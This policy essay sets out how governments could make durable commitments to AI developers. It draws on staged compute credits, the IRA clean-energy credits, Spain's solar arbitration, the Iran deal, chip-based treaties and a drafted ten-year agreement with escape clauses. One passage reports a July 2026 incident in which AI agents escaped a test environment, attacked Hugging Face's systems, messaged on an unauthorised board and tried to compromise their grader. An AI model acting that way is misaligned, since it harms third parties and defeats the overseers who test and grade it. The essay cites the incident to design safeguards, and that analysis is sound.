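Ten stages look better than forty here. Using forty would reduce the deposit by $180 million, but the government gets the deposit back if it keeps its commitments. The extra $150 million spent on checks could not be recovered.

Computing credits suit this design because nobody can take back computing time a developer has already used. The government could release one batch when outside testers finish examining a new model, another when an assessor confirms that the developer's model weights are secure, and a third after a year of complete incident reports. Public computers are too small for the largest developers, but the government could offer those developers electric power at a federal site in steps of, say, 200 megawatts.

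Some safety work can't be divided into stages that are useful on their own. A secure building, for example, protects nothing until it is finished. The government would have to pay for more of that work early and accept more risk itself. A neutral assessor with a deadline would help by deciding whether each stage is complete, because a government that wants to stop can always find fault with a test. But if the assessor had too few staff, releasing credits automatically after the deadline would have the same weakness as OpenAI's deadline for tests. Once the last credits are released, the developer has no further reason to keep up its duties, so a duty that lasts ten years needs credits that last as long.

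### Groups that defend a policy

Policies are also harder to reverse once companies and voters have planned around them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major reforms for years after Congress passed them. He found that reforms tended to last when they broke up the institutions that had served the old policy, and when companies and other groups invested heavily, expecting the new policy to stay.

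His best example is airline deregulation. In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of fares and routes, and it closed the agency responsible at the end of 1984. Airlines built hub airports and bought aircraft to suit the new market, low-cost carriers appeared, and some older airlines went bankrupt. Soon few airlines would have gained from a return to regulation.

The tax reform of 1986 was less durable. Congress removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but its tax committees kept their power to grant new breaks and used it. The top rate of income tax, which the reform had cut to 28 per cent, had risen to 39.6 per cent by 1993. A 1996 farm law was supposed to phase out subsidies tied to crop prices, but when prices fell, Congress began sending farmers emergency money in 1998 and restored price-linked subsidies in 2002. Most farmers had not changed their businesses in ways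 that gave them a stake in the reform.

Patashnik knew how these stories had turned out when he wrote about them, so a later law makes a fairer test.

### The clean-energy credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 offered tax credits, many lasting a decade, for clean electricity, electric cars, factories and much else. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Its supporters hoped that the investment would win over Republican districts. E2, a business group that favours the credits, counted 334 major projects in the first two years and found that Republican House districts had about 60 per cent of them and 85 per cent of the investment.

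Some of those districts' representatives defended the credits. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to ask their leaders not to rush into repeal. Nearly all of them then voted for the budget law that cut the credits, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

| Credit | What Congress did in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Electric cars** | Ended it after 30 September 2025, seven years early |
| **Home solar panels** | Ended it after 2025 |
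| **Wind and solar farms** | Limited it to projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 |
| **Clean hydrogen** | Required construction to start before 2028 instead of 2033 |
| **Nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric power, and grid batteries** | Kept the full credit for projects that start by the end of 2033, with new limits on Chinese suppliers |
| **Factories for batteries and solar parts** | Mostly kept it, with similar limits |
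| **Carbon capture** | Kept it, and raised it for some uses, such as extracting oil |

This pattern fits Patashnik's account fairly well. A family that has bought an electric car has already received its credit and loses nothing when the credit ends. The owner of a battery factory expects a payment on every unit for years, and the factory's workers would lose their jobs if it closed.

The wind industry's supporters in the Senate won developers more time to qualify for a tax credit but could not save the credit itself. The House bill would have required wind and solar projects to start construction within 60 days of the law's enactment. Senators from Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, joined Lisa Murkowski of Alaska in pressing for better terms, and the final law gave developers a year.

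The Treasury weakened even this gain in August 2025 by narrowing the definition of starting construction. Spending 5 per cent of a project's cost no longer counted, except for small solar projects.

Other explanations are possible. The cuts saved roughly $500 billion over ten years to help pay for tax reductions, so Congress had good reason to cut the expensive credits most. Nuclear power and carbon capture also had Republican supporters before 2022. The act had been in force for less than three years and much of the announced investment was not yet built, so the credits might have been safer by 2030. But most Republican members put loyalty to the party and its tax cuts ahead of local factories. A promise to AI developers that only one party supports would face the same danger.

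The growing business of AI auditing could create defenders of safety duties. Registered auditors, testing laboratories and security companies would lose work if a government dropped the duties, and a developer that has already paid for compliance may want its rivals to pay too. Businesses that earn money from each test might also defend tests that are no longer useful. On the compute side, a finished data centre pays local taxes but employs few people for its size. Its supporters also face organised opponents, as the ballot measures of November 2026 showed.

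### Spain's promise to solar investors

Domestic supporters may fail to protect a commitment, as they did in Spain, so investors sometimes bring claims abroad. In 2007 the Spanish government issued a decree setting fixed prices for electricity from new renewable plants. Most solar farms would receive 42 to 44 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, for 25 years, and a lower tariff after that. Under the decree, later tariff reviews would not affect plants already running. According to EU Reporter, the German solar investor SolEs Badajoz claimed a 25-year guarantee under this system.

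The offer was far too generous. The government had aimed for 371 megawatts of solar panels by 2010, but Spain had more than 3,000 by the end of 2008. Ministers did not let electricity bills rise enough to cover the tariffs and the system's other costs. By 2013, in the middle of a severe recession, the accumulated shortfall exceeded €25 billion.

In 2010 José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, the prime minister who had made the promise, limited the hours for which solar plants could earn the tariff. His conservative successor, Mariano Rajoy, stopped support for new plants in 2012 and then taxed all electricity generation at 7 per cent. In July 2013 Rajoy's government replaced the tariffs, even for existing plants, with payments meant to give a standard plant a "reasonable return" of about 7.4 per cent before tax over its lifetime. Past earnings counted towards that return, so a plant that had done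 well early would receive less later.

Foreign investors sued Spain under the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which lets them take a member state to arbitration. They brought 52 claims, and Spain has lost 27, according to Daily Jus' *2025 arbitration year in review spain* (2026). In *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2024), the Spanish government counted 14 wins by March 2024, some of them through annulled awards. Estimates of the total claimed range from almost €8 billion, a government figure that Pinsent Masons cites, to €10.6 billion, in a Spanish note in the italaw database.

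Investors who challenged only the early cuts did badly. PV Tech's *First international lawsuit ruling in favour of Spain’s feed-in tariff cuts* reports on a case brought by Charanne and Construction Investments, two shareholders in a Spanish solar company. The arbitrators held that the two investors, who were challenging the limits of 2010, could not legitimately have expected the rules to stay unchanged for the life of their plants. Most of the investors who won were challenging the changes of 2013, when Spain replaced the whole system. Arbitrators thus let Spain adjust the terms it had promised, but generally did not let it abandon them.

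The cases took a long time. The investment fund Eiser and a partner won €128 million in 2017. A review committee annulled the award in 2020 because one arbitrator appeared biased, and the investors had to start again. In October 2025, more than 12 years after Spain abolished the tariffs, a new tribunal awarded them €262 million (Mealey's, *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission*, 2025).

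Collecting the money has been harder still. By the end of 2022 Spain owed €1.2 billion and had paid nothing, according to Euronews (2022). In June 2025 it made its first payment under a court judgment enforcing one of these awards, according to the creditor's law firm, Gibson Dunn (2025). Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) gives the amount as €32 million, for an award to the Japanese company JGC. In October 2026 another 27 awards, worth about €1.75 billion, remained unpaid, according to El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026). Creditors say they are owed a further €595 million in interest and legal costs, according to OKDiario's *España condenada en Singapur a pagar 291 millones por los impagos*.

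Spain argues that European Union law forbids it to pay arbitration awards to investors from other member states. The Union's top court has ruled that the treaty does not allow arbitration between a member state and such investors. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one award, of €101 million to the investor Antin, would be unlawful state aid (*Commission Decision 2025 1235 Arbitration Award to Antin*, 2025). JGC's nationality probably helped it, since this objection does not cover Japanese investors.

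Courts outside Europe have mostly sided with the investors. El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) reports that American courts had issued 13 rulings against Spain by October 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *After Twin Cert Denials, D.C. Courts Cement Path for Enforcing Arbitral Awards* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused in June to hear Spain's appeal in one group of cases. An Australian court ordered Spain to pay €469 million under four awards. In October Singapore's highest court upheld the registration of one of those four, for €291 million, reasoning that a state that must recognise awards against other states must also accept the recognition of awards against itself. These amounts overlap because a creditor can pursue the same award in several countries but collect it only once.

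Even then, a creditor must find property it can lawfully seize. HFW's *Blasket Renewable Investments LLC v Kingdom of Spain 2025 FCA 1028* explains that the convention behind most of these awards leaves each country's rules on immunity from seizure in place. Blasket, an American company that collects on such awards, had obtained a seizure in Belgium, but a Brussels court annulled it on 20 October 2026 and returned €75.8 million to Spain, according to Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* (2026). Americans with claims against Iran did not have to search for property to seize because the money was already in a Dutch bank.

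The treaty was in force when Spain made its promise and did not prevent the cuts. The default did not keep investors away for good, either. Spain's solar panel capacity grew from less than 5,000 megawatts in 2018 to more than 30,000 by the end of 2024. Panels had become so cheap that most new owners could rely on market prices instead of the government's promise. A fall in costs would give less protection to an AI developer that depends on a government for power or licences.

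### Why only foreigners can use an investment treaty

Tens of thousands of Spanish households had put savings into small solar farms. They lost income just as the foreign funds did, but had to bring their claims in Spanish courts. Silván and Manzanedo (2025), in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, report that those courts fully dismissed virtually all claims over the 2010–2014 reforms.

Governments sign investment treaties to protect their own companies abroad, and in return they let the other side's companies bring claims against them. A government gains nothing from its treaty partner by giving its own citizens the same right, and it assumes those citizens can lobby, vote and sue at home, which foreigners may find harder. The convention that governs most of the Spanish cases therefore requires the investor to come from another member state.

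Companies can sometimes get around this by investing through a foreign subsidiary. NextEra, an American company, brought its claim against Spain through Dutch subsidiaries. But companies must set up this structure before a dispute is foreseeable. In 2015 arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's challenge to Australia's plain cigarette packaging because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after the government announced the policy.

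Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so a South Korean developer could bring a claim against the United States over a data centre in Texas, under the two countries' trade agreement, but OpenAI could not. That agreement has a large exception for essential security, and arbitrators must accept a government's decision to invoke it. American developers also have little protection in the largest European markets, because the United States has no treaty that would let them bring such a claim against Britain, France or Germany. Because these treaties protect investments, they do not help the public if a government drops a safety duty.

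States can also withdraw from treaties. Spain withdrew from the Energy Charter Treaty in April 2025, although the treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years. Similar protection would be useful in a promise to AI developers, because a government that withdrew would still be open to claims from developers that had already invested.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Governments often make agreements with one another that no court can enforce. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate, where he lacked the 67 votes for a treaty. The State Department described it as political commitments. That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the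 stroke of a pen".

Iran first took the steps that were hardest to undo. It shipped about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium abroad, put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The United States lifted its main nuclear sanctions only after that, in January 2016, partly through waivers that the president had to keep renewing.

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day that spring to less than half a million in 2019. Companies lost business too. Iran Air had ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus and 80 from Boeing. Both manufacturers needed American export licences, and by the time Washington revoked them, Airbus had delivered three aircraft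 and Boeing none.

The negotiators had planned mainly for cheating by Iran. Under a "snapback" clause, any of the other parties could bring back United Nations sanctions after a serious breach, and no country could veto this. Britain, France and Germany used the clause to restore sanctions in September 2025. The agreement had no comparable penalty for the United States if it left. Iran's main protection was its ability to enrich uranium beyond the agreed limits, which it began to do in 2019. The agreement gave Iran about 28 months of valuable sanctions relief, which ended under the next US president.

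A treaty might have lasted longer, chiefly because approval would have required support from both parties. Treaty status alone would not have protected it. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, but Trump withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian violations. Congress can try to stop a president from withdrawing alone. In 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, though no court has tested whether that is constitutional. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty.

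### Agreements that use chips as the penalty

Chips could give an international AI agreement a penalty that the Iran deal lacked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft agreement. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold common in current laws. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site.

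A country could leave the treaty if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year, it would also have to transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control abroad or make them permanently unusable. Many arms treaties require notice, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware requirement goes beyond the precedents they found.

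A country suspected of a breach would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The agreement's Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, could require extra monitoring, demand that a country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, others would be allowed to sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb them. The council would review such actions afterwards.

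These terms would make domestic safety duties very hard to loosen. A president who wanted to let American companies train larger models could not do so just by revoking an order, because the country would first have to surrender its chips or openly break the agreement. The agreement promises developers little, since it would preserve their access to chips for running existing models but end the business of training better ones.

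The penalty is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Either might leave and refuse to give up its chips, and the other members would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. Inspections of suspicious sites need the council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory, though each would also run its own intelligence operations. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons.

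Some proposed measures would not depend on anyone's willingness to fight. Both sides could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also place chips in third countries, as Patell and Guest proposed. The switches would need very strong security, since a thief or a hostile official could use one to shut down a country's computing even if nobody had breached the agreement.

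*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies more on reward. An international agency would certify that a country properly regulates its frontier developers, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. Governments would likewise let a domestic company build up a large concentration of chips only if it accepted oversight. Belfield notes that chips suit this approach better than nuclear goods do, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of nuclear dual-use equipment on the main control list.

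Because newer chips keep replacing old ones, a country would have to stay certified to keep up. A government that dropped its safety duties would lose its next shipment of chips, so it would have a continuing reason to fulfill those duties. Developers could also expect to keep their compute access as long as their country stayed certified and they met its rules.

It would bind importing countries much better than it would bind the United States, which controls most of the supply of advanced chips and is unlikely to refuse them to its own companies. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which dominate chip manufacturing and the machines for it, could in theory apply the rule to the United States, but both depend on American support. The US government's approval of H200 sales to China also shows that it can use chip exports for purposes unrelated to safety. If chips became one more item in trade talks,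 certification would lose much of its value. China's own chip production would weaken the scheme further.

All these penalties depend on someone detecting a breach. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to assess how well states could check one another's compliance.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
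|---|---|---|
| **Pooling resources for a shared project** | Yes | Yes |
| **Sharing AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| **Rules on what data centres compute** | No | Yes |
| **Rules on AI weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they cannot yet reliably tell what the chips are computing without seeing secrets that a government or company wants to protect. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which data centres would install simple devices to record evidence of their work. A separate data centre, checked by both sides, would analyse that evidence without revealing its contents. Neither the devices nor the separate data centre exists at the necessary scale.

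States could therefore begin with promises that others can already check, such as delivering chips or paying into a joint testing centre. Scher and colleagues outline a similar sequence that starts with public declarations and a hotline, moves to confidential yearly reports on powerful systems, and only later adds binding limits. If either government stopped at an early stage, the other would have given up little. But neither would yet have a treaty that could keep its own domestic safety rules in place.

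## Terms for changing a promise when the facts change

Heavy penalties for breaking a promise make it harder for a government to drop one that turns out to be a mistake. This is a bigger danger in AI than in solar tariffs or telephone licences, because nobody knows which safety duties the next generation of models will need. A government that commits to a rule for ten years may choose the wrong one and then have to pay to replace it.

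### The case against binding early

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should keep their options open. It starts from four assumptions: AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years; nobody can say what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; it will need some government oversight because of its military uses; and the capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

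Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing to regulate later. In practice this means reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security and many more expert staff. Most of these measures place little burden on developers. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

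Their best example of a rule that quickly became outdated is California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to be difficult too.

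They also object to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably have taken years to reverse the ban or pass federal rules to replace the state laws.

But the government's freedom to change a promise creates a risk for the developer. In the earlier investment example, a 10 per cent yearly risk of reversal was enough to stop a $2 billion investment in safety. Winter and Bullock largely avoid this problem because the measures they recommend are cheap. Their strategy is less helpful for duties that take years and billions of dollars to carry out, such as protecting a data centre against foreign spies.

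*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report mainly about AI agents, calls the ability to commit "dual-use" because anyone who can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Perimeter made retaliation more credible by leaving people little chance to stop it, even after a false alarm. The report also warns that others can exploit an inflexible commitment. For example, a developer with guaranteed power could cut its safety budget without losing that power. One remedy the report suggests is to let the parties renegotiate on fair terms when circumstances change.

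Long promises may favour today's large developers. Few companies could sign an agreement that began with $2 billion of safety spending, and a company that reached the frontier in 2030 would have no protection against new rules. The American think tank IFP proposes that any early policy on automated AI research should avoid creating a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. A government could offer the same terms to every developer that qualifies, but it would have to fund each one. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns of a further risk in agreements among the leaders, which is that competitors who jointly slow their development could face claims that they are illegally restricting output.

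Voters in 2030 may also want different rules from the ones a government promised in 2026. If the agreement provides for compensation, they can still change the rules, but the earlier government may have set the compensation so high that they have little choice. Flexibility can also reduce democratic control. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that an agency gives citizens less say when it skips public comment to act quickly.

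### A rule that officials can override at a price

Economists have studied this choice in monetary policy. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a central banker who is stricter about inflation than the public keeps inflation lower, but does too little to protect jobs after a large shock, such as a jump in oil prices. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. Similarly, an AI regulator whose main task was to keep developers' terms stable could be reliable in ordinary years but slow to act after a serious accident.

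Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, provide a model that shows when a rigid rule is better than letting officials decide freely. Let k be the strength of the government's temptation to depart from its promise once others have acted. Let V be the variance of unforeseen shocks, which measures how large they tend to be, and let a be the weight society puts on staying close to the promised course. In a simple version of the model, the rule is better when

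k²/a > V/(1 + a)

The left side is the extra loss from leaving officials free to choose, which arises because people expect officials to give in to temptation and act on that expectation. The right side is the extra loss from a rule that cannot respond to shocks. Both may be large in AI policy, because elections and accidents create strong temptations and new capabilities can arrive without warning.

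In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise. A strict central banker makes the decisions in normal times, but the government can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. Because of the penalty, it will do so only after a large shock. The banker knows this and responds to extreme shocks without waiting for the government to step in.

Flood and Isard analyse a similar arrangement, in which officials follow a simple rule but can depart from it if they accept a fixed penalty. The table uses their formulas to show the expected loss to society, so lower numbers are better. The calculations assume that k and a equal 1 and that every shock in the range is equally likely. The override column also assumes the penalty is at its best level.

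| Range of shocks | Rigid rule | Free choice | Rule with an override | How often officials override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1.33 | 2.17 | 1.33 | Never |
| −2 to 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2.06 | 38% of the time |
| −4 to 4 | 6.33 | 4.67 | 4.26 | 63% of the time |

The override improves most on both alternatives when shocks are neither very small nor very large. In the last row, officials set the rule aside more often than they follow it, so a developer could hardly rely on the rule. Flood and Isard also thought that a country might find the right penalty only by experiment. They listed "horizon-expanding inventions", wars and market panics among the events for which nobody can write a rule in advance.

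Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, point out a practical weakness in such overrides. The British Treasury can temporarily instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and New Zealand's government has a similar power. People will disagree about what counts as extreme, so an opportunistic government can intervene too early.

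Mihov and Sibert suggest a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. In their model, a new member who would like to raise inflation may hold back after small shocks to gain a reputation for toughness, but will respond to a large one, so nobody has to define an emergency. An AI safety commission could work similarly, but after *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss its members. Experts chosen under a contract might be harder to replace.

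### The parts of an escape clause

An escape clause must specify what triggers a change, who decides whether the trigger has been met, how much notice is due, who pays and when the promise ends.

The trigger should be something testers can check. If-then commitments, which require a developer to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of ability, are a useful source of such triggers. In an example from Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, the trigger is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

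The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevented it from giving such advice. It would also have to store the model where terrorists were highly unlikely to be able to steal it. If the developer could not do both, it should not release or even keep the model.

Nobody can safely run the full experiment, so testers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, provided the testers have drawn out its full ability, but one that does well may only have memorised similar answers. Karnofsky therefore suggests a safety buffer, so that precautions start when tests show that the dangerous ability is near.

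A trigger can also depend on a developer's activities. IFP proposes thresholds for the automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or new applications.

Even a good list can omit the event that matters. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills. According to Holland & Knight, about 95 per cent of them were running an internal research model. Hundreds of the agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

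A contract written in 2025 would not have covered this event if it imposed duties only when a developer released a model or when a model could help make biological weapons. Sanger (2026) writes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that, by the companies' own account, the warning systems of recent years had failed. An escape clause therefore needs a general trigger for serious surprises as well as a list of specific capabilities.

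A general trigger gives more power to whoever interprets it. If the government decided alone, it could call almost anything an emergency, while a developer with a veto could block a necessary change. The nuclear backfit rule carries the first risk, since the regulator decides when its safety exceptions apply. A neutral panel that must decide quickly is a reasonable compromise.

The notice period should depend on what the government wants to do. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* quotes David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, as saying that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks". At that pace, two years' notice of a new safety test would be far too long. But a developer that has built a data centre may need at least a year to replace its power supply. The government could have the power to pause a model at short notice, but be required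 to give longer notice before withdrawing a site.

To override a promise, the government must pay compensation. Suppose officials would gain $500 million in political benefits by breaking a promise for convenience, but would avoid $5 billion of harm by breaking it in a real emergency. Setting compensation between those amounts would stop the first breach and allow the second. In practice, nobody can measure these gains this precisely, and officials may ignore compensation that comes out of another agency's budget unless the money is already in escrow.

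An end date lets later voters reconsider the promise without paying to leave. It also weakens cooperation as the date approaches.

Karnofsky mentions another kind of escape clause, for voluntary commitments. It would let a developer stop complying if a rival without such commitments were close to building more capable models. This would protect careful companies but remove their safety duties when competition was most intense. Where the government has the power, it would do better to impose the same duties on the rival.

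### A ten-year agreement in six clauses

The agreement below is hypothetical and uses the figures from the earlier investment example. It assumes that Congress has authorised the Energy Department to offer the same terms to any qualifying frontier developer.

The wording of these clauses follows a standard from American law, which requires agreements that reduce the security risks of foreign investment to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of such agreements criticises the White House accord for stating what companies "believe" they "should" do. Nobody can prove that a company has broken such a statement, so the clauses use "shall" for every duty.

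1. Safety duties. The developer shall spend $2 billion at the start on listed security and testing measures, maintain them for ten years, and report within 72 hours any model that escapes a test. A named university may enforce these duties, and nobody may waive them without its consent.
2. Compute. The department shall provide a site and power worth $400 million a year unless the assessor finds a breach of clause 1.
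3. Certification. An independent assessor shall approve the developer's testing and security procedures for three years at a time and check each year that the developer follows them. The parties shall deposit ten years of the assessor's fees in advance. The approval shall not cover any individual model.
4. Changes. The department may add duties if a model reaches a capability on a list that CAISI updates each year, or if an event reveals a serious danger that the list missed. Three experts, one chosen by each side and the third by those two, shall accept or reject the duties within 30 days. The department may pause the model until they decide.
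5. Price. The parties shall share the cost of new duties equally, up to $500 million each. If the department withdraws the site or power for any reason except a breach, it shall give one year's notice and pay $900 million if access ends in year two, falling by $100 million for each later year. An escrow account shall hold the government's money.
6. Breach and end. A developer that breaks clause 1 shall repay twice what it saved and lose a tenth of its power each month until it complies. The agreement shall end after ten years.

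The notice and payment in clause 5 raise the break-even risk of reversal from 6.2 per cent a year to about 13 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, the promise is worth about $2.12 billion to the developer with these terms and $1.68 billion without them. This calculation assumes the government pays on time and leaves out the developer's half of any new duties. The government would have to put up to $1.4 billion in escrow for each developer, or up to $8.4 billion for six.

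### A dangerous new capability

Suppose that at the end of year four, tests suggest an unreleased model will soon be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The list includes this capability, so the department pauses the model and asks for stricter access controls, which the experts approve. If the controls cost $80 million a year for the remaining six years, each side pays half, or $240 million. The developer keeps its site and its power, so it has less reason to hide the test result than if it could lose them by reporting it.

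An escape like the one in July 2026 would come under the general trigger. Under the reporting duty, the department would learn of it within three days, but only if the developer noticed it. The experts might disagree about whether the danger was serious, and 30 days is a long time when a new model can appear in weeks. The developer could also keep working on a successor, because clause 4 pauses only the model in question. A better draft would cover any model trained with the paused model's help.

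If the new duties cost more than $1 billion in total, the agreement does not settle who pays the rest. The parties would have to bargain during a crisis, when either could exploit the other's need for a quick answer. Rivals that had not signed would have no new duties until Congress acted.

### A hostile new administration

Suppose a new president decides in year three to end the arrangement. The developer still receives that year's benefit, loses its access in year four and collects $700 million. It has then recovered $1.9 billion of the $2 billion it spent, ignoring the time value of money. The president cannot block the payment by leaving it out of the next budget, because the money is already in escrow.

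The agreement protects the developer much less against pressure from other parts of the government. The Commerce Department could still order a model taken offline under export law, and the Pentagon could exclude the developer as a supply-chain risk. The administration could also delay changes by refusing to name its expert, so the contract needs another way to appoint one.

An administration that was hostile to the safety duties but friendly to the developer might offer to ignore clause 1 and keep supplying power. The university could then sue to enforce the duties, but American universities depend heavily on federal research grants, so it might hesitate to challenge the government. A charity with its own endowment would be a more independent enforcer, though it might know less about testing models. Congress could also pass a law removing the right to sue.

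### A breach by the developer

Suppose the developer saves $100 million by skipping tests in year five, but must repay $200 million if the assessor catches it. Skipping the tests loses money on average if the chance of being caught is above one half. The statute should expressly authorise the double repayment, because American courts often refuse to enforce contract penalties well above the actual loss.

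If the developer still refuses to run the tests, its power falls each month by a tenth of the original amount, reaching zero in the tenth month. A full year of refusal would cost it $250 million of power. Officials can carry out these small steps more easily than a sudden shutdown, especially if hospitals or the military use the developer's models.

Officials may still be reluctant to cut the power. Mihov and Sibert report a similar criticism that contracts letting governments punish central banks only move the commitment problem from the bank to the government. The university could ask a court to order the cuts, but by the end of year ten the developer would have no future power to lose. A deposit from the developer, returned a year after the agreement ended, would give it a reason to meet its duties until the end.

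### A budget cut

If Congress stops funding the site or its power, the developer receives the same payment as after any other withdrawal. If the cut is sudden, the developer could still lose its year's notice, because officials generally cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, and it would then have to sue over the lost year. The annual checks could continue because the parties will have paid the assessor's fees in advance.

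The agreement protects less well against cuts to CAISI, which updates the list of dangerous capabilities. If CAISI lost most of its staff, the list would go out of date, and the department might have too few experts to notice a new danger or design a response. The developer would keep its power and pass its yearly checks, but those checks would use tests written for older models.
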